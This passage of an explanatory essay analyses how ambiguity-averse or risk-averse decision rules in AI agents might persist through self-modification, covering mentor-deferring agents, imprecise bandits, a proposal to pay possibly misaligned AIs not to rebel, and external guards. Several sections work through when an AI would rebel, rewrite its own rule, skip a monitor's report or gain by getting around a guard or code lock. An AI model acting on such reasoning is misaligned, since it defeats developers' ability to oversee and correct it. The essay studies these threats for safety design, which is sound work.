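- It estimates how well a mentor would do, using a world-model and a model of the mentor drawn at random according to their probabilities. If the estimate beats its own worst case by more than a random margin, or if that worst case is zero, the mentor picks the action. Otherwise the agent takes the next action in its policy.

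The mentor may be a person or a policy that the designers already trust. Suppose the agent thinks the mystery coin is equally likely to have a 0.4 or a 0.6 chance of heads, and β is 0.95. It considers both possibilities and refuses bet 1. If it watches the coin and sees eight more heads than tails, the 0.6 model alone covers 96 percent of the probability, which is more than β, so the agent drops the other model and accepts the bet. The agent becomes less cautious as it gathers evidence, except where plausible models still disagree.

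Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its chance of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. They also prove that designers can choose a broad class of events and, for any event in it that has never happened, set β high enough that the agent will probably never be the one to cause it, even if nobody thought to name that event. The proofs assume that the true environment is among the agent's world-models and the true mentor among its mentor-models. Running the agent would also take far too much computation in general.

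The whole procedure has to persist, including the large set of models and the mentor. In Cohen and Hutter's model, actions affect what the agent observes and earns but never the procedure that picks the next action. The agent also solves its problem afresh at every step, which makes it a choice-by-choice maxmin agent. In the fair-coin game, it plans to accept either bet but refuses after the toss. It doesn't foresee the refusal because it evaluates each policy as if it will stick to it. It therefore sees no gain in rewriting itself, whereas a version that could predict its own choices would.

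The precedent theorem might nevertheless cover the first rewrite. Suppose the chosen class includes the event "the agent changes its own decision rule", and this has never happened. Until it does, the agent is still running the original procedure, so the theorem applies, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably not make the first change. Its pessimism about an untested rewrite would keep its ambiguity aversion about coins in place. This extension is an inference from the theorem, and it has gaps. The mentor could make the first change, and developers who routinely update a system set the precedent themselves. An agent that writes a separate program to act for it also may not count as having changed its own rule.

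Later work in this line replaces reward with imitation. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) gives finite bounds on an imitator's errors in general environments, while earlier results described only behaviour in the limit. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) uses a pessimistic imitator to restrain another system. Developers often train a model for reward while penalizing it for straying from a trusted policy. If they have only an approximation of that policy, the penalty may be too weak in unfamiliar situations. The pessimistic imitator gives each action no more probability than any plausible model of the demonstrator does, and asks for help with the remaining probability. If the imitator is set to be cautious enough, the penalty for straying from it is at least as strong as one based on the trusted policy itself.

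Asking for help takes up human time, but the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time, so the chance of asking can be 10 percent or more on only a finite number of steps. If the trusted demonstrator would never rewrite the system, the penalty should discourage rewriting too. But the penalty applies during training, so a system that could later retrain itself could leave it out.

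### Learning with a guaranteed minimum

Kosoy's infra-Bayesian programme offers a different kind of guarantee. Each set of regularities that an agent knows about its world lets it secure some expected utility. If the agent's hypotheses are learnable and one of them is true, a sufficiently patient agent should eventually earn at least the amount that hypothesis lets it secure. The programme uses the worst case because the best case would give no such guarantee.

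In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) works this out for an agent that repeatedly chooses among the arms of a gambling machine. Each arm has a fixed but unknown credal set, which is a closed, convex set of priors. On each round, an adversary picks any distribution from the chosen arm's set. The agent's regret is how far it falls short of the most it could guarantee if it knew the sets. Kosoy gives an algorithm and proves a limit on its regret for certain kinds of hypotheses.

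In the mystery coin example, one arm is bet 1, the other is no bet, and the adversary resets the coin's bias every round. If the chance of heads can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, the value of the game is 0, and an agent that always refuses has no regret, even if the adversary happens to choose 0.6 every time and accepting would have earned 16 cents a round. If the range is 0.5 to 0.7, bet 1 is worth at least 5 cents a round, and the agent should accept. An agent that doesn't know the range has to learn which case it is in.

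*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) points out that competing with the worst-case value of the true hypothesis is easier than the more common goal of competing with whichever hypothesis looks best in hindsight. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes a multi-step problem in which the agent knows only that a recommended action keeps a certain average above a threshold. A designer might well know this kind of thing about a complex system.

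The guarantee lasts only if successors keep the sets, the worst-case standard and, in problems with several steps, the offsets that record what the plan would have earned in other branches. The infra-Bayesian update helps because an agent that will carry out its best plan has no reason to install a different rule. But the bandit results do not cover an agent that can alter itself. No arm of the machine changes the algorithm that chooses the arms, and a bad round does not affect the next one. An agent can learn about bet 1 by taking it a few times, but if it tries a bad rewrite, the original algorithm may never run again. Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids such trials because it is pessimistic about anything new, and it leaves exploring to its mentor.

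### Putting the caution in the utility function

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill wrote for that research organisation, does without ambiguity aversion. It proposes training AIs so that extra money, computing power and other resources matter less to them the more they have. If such an AI turned out to have goals its developers never intended, they could pay it not to rebel. The recommended utility function, for wealth w in dollars, is

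u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

with α = 0.01 as the running example. This is the attitude that Zhang and colleagues and Dhoot and colleagues tried to train into models.

Suppose an AI gets utility 1 − e^(−0.01x) from x dollars, so its utility never exceeds 1. It thinks a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of winning it the universe and otherwise leaves it with nothing, so rebelling is worth at most 0.5. It also thinks its developers are 51 percent likely to honour an offer of x dollars, so cooperating is worth 0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)). The AI prefers to cooperate once x passes 100 × ln 51, or about $393. If it discounts later payments at 10 percent a year, a wage of roughly 10 cents a day is enough. At the same odds, an AI that valued resources in direct proportion to their quantity would cooperate only if offered more than about 98 percent of the universe.

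This function has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). Thornley and MacAskill choose it for several reasons. The function has an upper limit, so no prize is large enough to outweigh a better chance of modest pay. A CARA agent also makes the same choices among gambles whatever its wealth, so it does not take more risks as it gets richer. By contrast, the bettor with square-root utility refused a fair-coin bet when it had 50 cents and accepted when it had $100. Developers can also tell whether a choice fits the target without knowing how rich the AI thinks it is, which makes it easier to reward the AI accurately.

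CARA does not guard against unknown odds, because a CARA agent uses a single probability for each event and is cautious only about large sums. With α = 0.01, an agent that gives the mystery coin an even chance of heads values bet 1 at nearly 5 cents and accepts it. If the agent overestimates its chance of a successful rebellion, the upper limit on its utility will not correct the mistake.

A maxmin agent would not necessarily be safer. Suppose it has the same utility function, but thinks a rebellion has a 30 to 60 percent chance of success and that its chance of being paid for cooperating is between 20 and 90 percent. In the worst case, rebelling is worth 0.3 and cooperating at most 0.2, so it rebels. Developers would need to make the odds of payment clear as well as high, because the agent judges cooperation by the lowest chance of payment it considers possible.

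### Could an AI reason its way out?

Thornley and MacAskill address the worry that a sophisticated AI would abandon its risk aversion. They concede that the AI's preference for a 51 percent chance of $394 over a 50 percent chance of the universe seems unwise to us, but argue that the AI has none of the usual reasons to change. A CARA agent maximizes expected utility, so it satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and avoids the usual money pumps. If its probabilities are coherent, it also avoids the usual Dutch books.

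They contrast this with rank-dependent utility theory, in which an agent knows the odds but gives extra weight to the worse outcomes. In one simple version, the agent values a gamble as if it would play twice and keep the worse result. Take a bet that wins $110 or loses $100 at even odds. The worse of two results is a loss three times in four, so the agent values the bet at −$47.50 and refuses. But it values a package of 1,000 independent bets at about +$3,100, because bad luck largely averages out. It therefore wants to commit to a series of bets that it would refuse one at a time. This is the same conflict as in the fair-coin case, except that the odds are known. Rank-dependent theory also violates the independence axiom, so an agent that follows it may be vulnerable to the usual money pumps.

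A CARA agent has no such conflict. It accepts a gamble X only if the average of e^(−αX) is below 1. For the bet above with α = 0.01, the average is about 1.53, so it refuses. For two independent gambles,

E[e^(−α(X+Y))] = E[e^(−αX)] × E[e^(−αY)],

and if both factors are above 1, so is their product. The agent therefore refuses the package of 1,000 bets too, although the package has an expected gain of $5,000. The same calculation protects it from an argument about copies, in which many copies of a risk-averse agent agree to take risks because the group as a whole would almost certainly gain.

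The argument removes the known reasons for an agent to give up CARA, but it doesn't prove that there are no others. It fits with earlier results about agents that protect their utility functions. *Model-based Utility Functions* extends that protection to the agent's discount rate, which matters because the wage depends on how much the AI cares about later payments. The case is much weaker for a choice-by-choice maxmin agent, because a coin toss can give it a reason to change its rule.

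A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter suggested that Scott Garrabrant's "geometric rationality" might support the idea that risk aversion can survive reflection. The reply was that Garrabrant's theory seems to reject the independence axiom, whereas the proposed risk aversion is compatible with expected utility. The stability argument therefore doesn't support every kind of caution. It doesn't support ambiguity aversion, because an agent that prefers hedges violates the classical independence axiom.

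Other readers raised objections that the axioms do not cover. One argued that the developers are a danger to the AI, since on any day they might cut its pay or fail to protect it. Over many years, this risk could exceed the one-time risk of an escape attempt. Thornley replied that the AI behaves almost as if it were short-sighted. At any moment it cares mainly about its next $400, which at $10 a day it will very probably receive within 40 days, whereas an escape attempt carries an immediate risk.

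The same reader also described an all-or-nothing war, in which resources are nearly worthless until the AI has enough to win and then become extremely valuable. An AI in that war could want to gamble for resources without any change in its deeper values. Thornley accepted this, but thought it unlikely that an AI would see no other way to reduce the chance of disaster. This kind of objection seems more serious to me, because the AI's attitude to money depends on what money can buy. Suppose its ultimate goal is paperclips, with α = 0.01 per paperclip, and a dollar buys one. If the price of a paperclip rises to $10,000, the AI's α per dollar falls to 0.000001, and the payment needed in the earlier example rises from about $393 to about $3.9 million, although the AI has kept its values and made no mistake.

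Another objection was that an AI good at moral philosophy would be uncertain about its values, including the ones its training gave it. Thornley answered that human philosophers often endorse a theory without acting on it, and that developers could aim to make risk aversion a similar outer limit on the AI's behaviour. This is a reasonable hope, but it makes the proposal depend on training rather than on the logic of CARA. Critics also doubted that risk aversion learned on small gambles would persist in an AI with badly misaligned goals, and Thornley said he was not confident it would. He and MacAskill present risk aversion as an extra safeguard and accept that it fails against an AI nearly certain of winning.

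### What each successor does to a safety case

A safety case is the developers' argument that a system is safe enough to use. Suppose one relies on tests in which a choice-by-choice maxmin agent refused bet 1. The table shows, in cents, what might happen after a rewrite.

| Successor | Bet 1 is the only offer: worst case of its plan | Fair coin picks the bet: worst case of its plan | Fair coin picks the bet: worst case once it sees the offer |
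|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-utility maximizer, heads at 0.5 | −6 | +5 | −6 |
| Policy-level maxmin | 0 | +5 | −6 |
| The agent, unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected-utility maximizer loses the guarantee. It accepts bet 1 even without a hedge, and its safety then depends on whether 0.5 is a good estimate. A successor with a carefully matched prior could behave as well as the policy-level agent on a problem the original agent foresaw, but the developers would have to recheck the prior for every new problem.

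The policy-level agent keeps a different guarantee from the one the developers tested. Its whole plan for the fair-coin game is worth at least 5 cents, and it still refuses bet 1 when that is the only possible offer. But after the toss it accepts a bet with a worst case of −6 cents, which its predecessor always refused. If the stakes were a million times larger, the same reasoning would lead it to accept a possible expected loss of $60,000. An overseer who reads the log will see what looks like a bad gamble, but not the offer that would have balanced it.

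The hedge may also benefit the wrong people. If one town bears the losses on bet 1 and another would have received the gains on bet 2, the plan's good worst case does little to help the first town once the coin has landed heads. A safety case for this successor must specify whose losses may offset whose gains, and must also address false claims about the toss, like the dishonest bookmaker's.

An unchanged agent still behaves as it did in the tests, but it also still prefers to commit itself. It will pay up to 5 cents a round to answer before the toss, and it will pay to avoid news about whether two coins match. In a deployed system, an agent that avoids information could skip a diagnostic check or ignore a monitor's report. If the agent later gains the ability to edit its code or delegate to another program, the developers' tests no longer show what will make the choices.

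### Three ways to make caution last

Designers could build the agent from the start to apply its ambiguity aversion to whole policies rather than single choices. Of the three responses, only this one keeps ambiguity aversion while removing the agent's reason to discard it, at least in games the agent can foresee. However, the agent has to find good plans for whole problems and remember what those plans would have earned in branches that never happened. Its designers also have to accept individual gambles that look bad at the time.

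Training must evaluate complete policies by their worst case, and the model must learn to judge plans the same way. No experiment has yet shown a trained model doing this, and Aryal and colleagues have not yet tested their programmed agent on multi-step planning.

Putting the caution into the utility function makes it more likely to last, but gives up protection against wrong probabilities. It can also make the AI refuse gambles that its designers want it to take. For example, the agent that minds losses one and a half times as much as gains refuses bet 1 even on a coin it knows to be fair. CARA avoids this problem at small stakes, but if α is too high, an AI may prefer stealing a small sum with near certainty to earning more with less certainty.

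The training also has to reach cases where the odds are unclear. Thornley and MacAskill observe that if developers train an AI on lotteries with stated odds, it might be risk-averse at a roulette table but not when it considers rebelling. They therefore suggest paying an AI during ordinary reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards good performance. The payments would make its utility rise in step with its reward. If A is the AI's accumulated wealth and r_t the reward at step t, then, leaving out discounting, the developers choose each payment so that

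u(A_t) − u(A_(t−1)) = βr_t,

where β is now a fixed scale for converting reward into utility. Adding up the steps gives a final utility of β times the total reward, plus a constant, so a policy with a higher expected reward also has a higher expected utility. For an AI that starts with nothing, with α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, three successive rewards of 1 would earn $10.54, $11.78 and $13.35. The payments grow because each extra dollar adds less utility. Developers need not know what odds the AI assigns to anything. But the method shows only that training rewards behaviour that fits CARA, and the AI might learn to seek the reward for some other reason. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, which used more conventional methods, the trained caution carried over only partly to astronomical stakes.

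The remaining response is to restrict self-modification from outside. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, an agent whose only available policy is its present one is a standard agent that cannot modify itself. Guarantees like Cohen and Hutter's then apply as written, if their other assumptions hold. This response makes training easiest, because the agent need not want to keep its rule. However, it requires more security, because the restriction must also cover helper programs. Developers who retrain the system must also check its attitude to ambiguity again.

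A system outside the agent could also supply the caution. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) derives limits on the probability that an action causes harm, using every theory of the world that remains probable enough given the evidence. Suppose the true theory started with a probability of 1 percent and the developers accept a 5 percent chance of ever wrongly discarding it. They must then set the cutoff for keeping a theory below 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000. With at least 95 percent probability, the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest estimate among the remaining theories, so a guard can block any action for which that estimate is too high. The developers must be able to define harm, and they must expect false alarms, because a single far-fetched theory can cause the guard to block a harmless action.

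Such a guard checks actions one at a time, so it can recreate the fair-coin problem. If it blocks every bet with a negative worst case, it blocks both bets after the toss, and the agent gives up 5 cents a round. Over 1,000 rounds, an agent that wanted to accept the bets would gain up to $50 by getting around the guard. A choice-by-choice agent behind a lock on its code has the same incentive to evade the lock. A policy-level agent gains nothing by escaping a lock that only preserves its rule, so the first and third responses work better together than alone.
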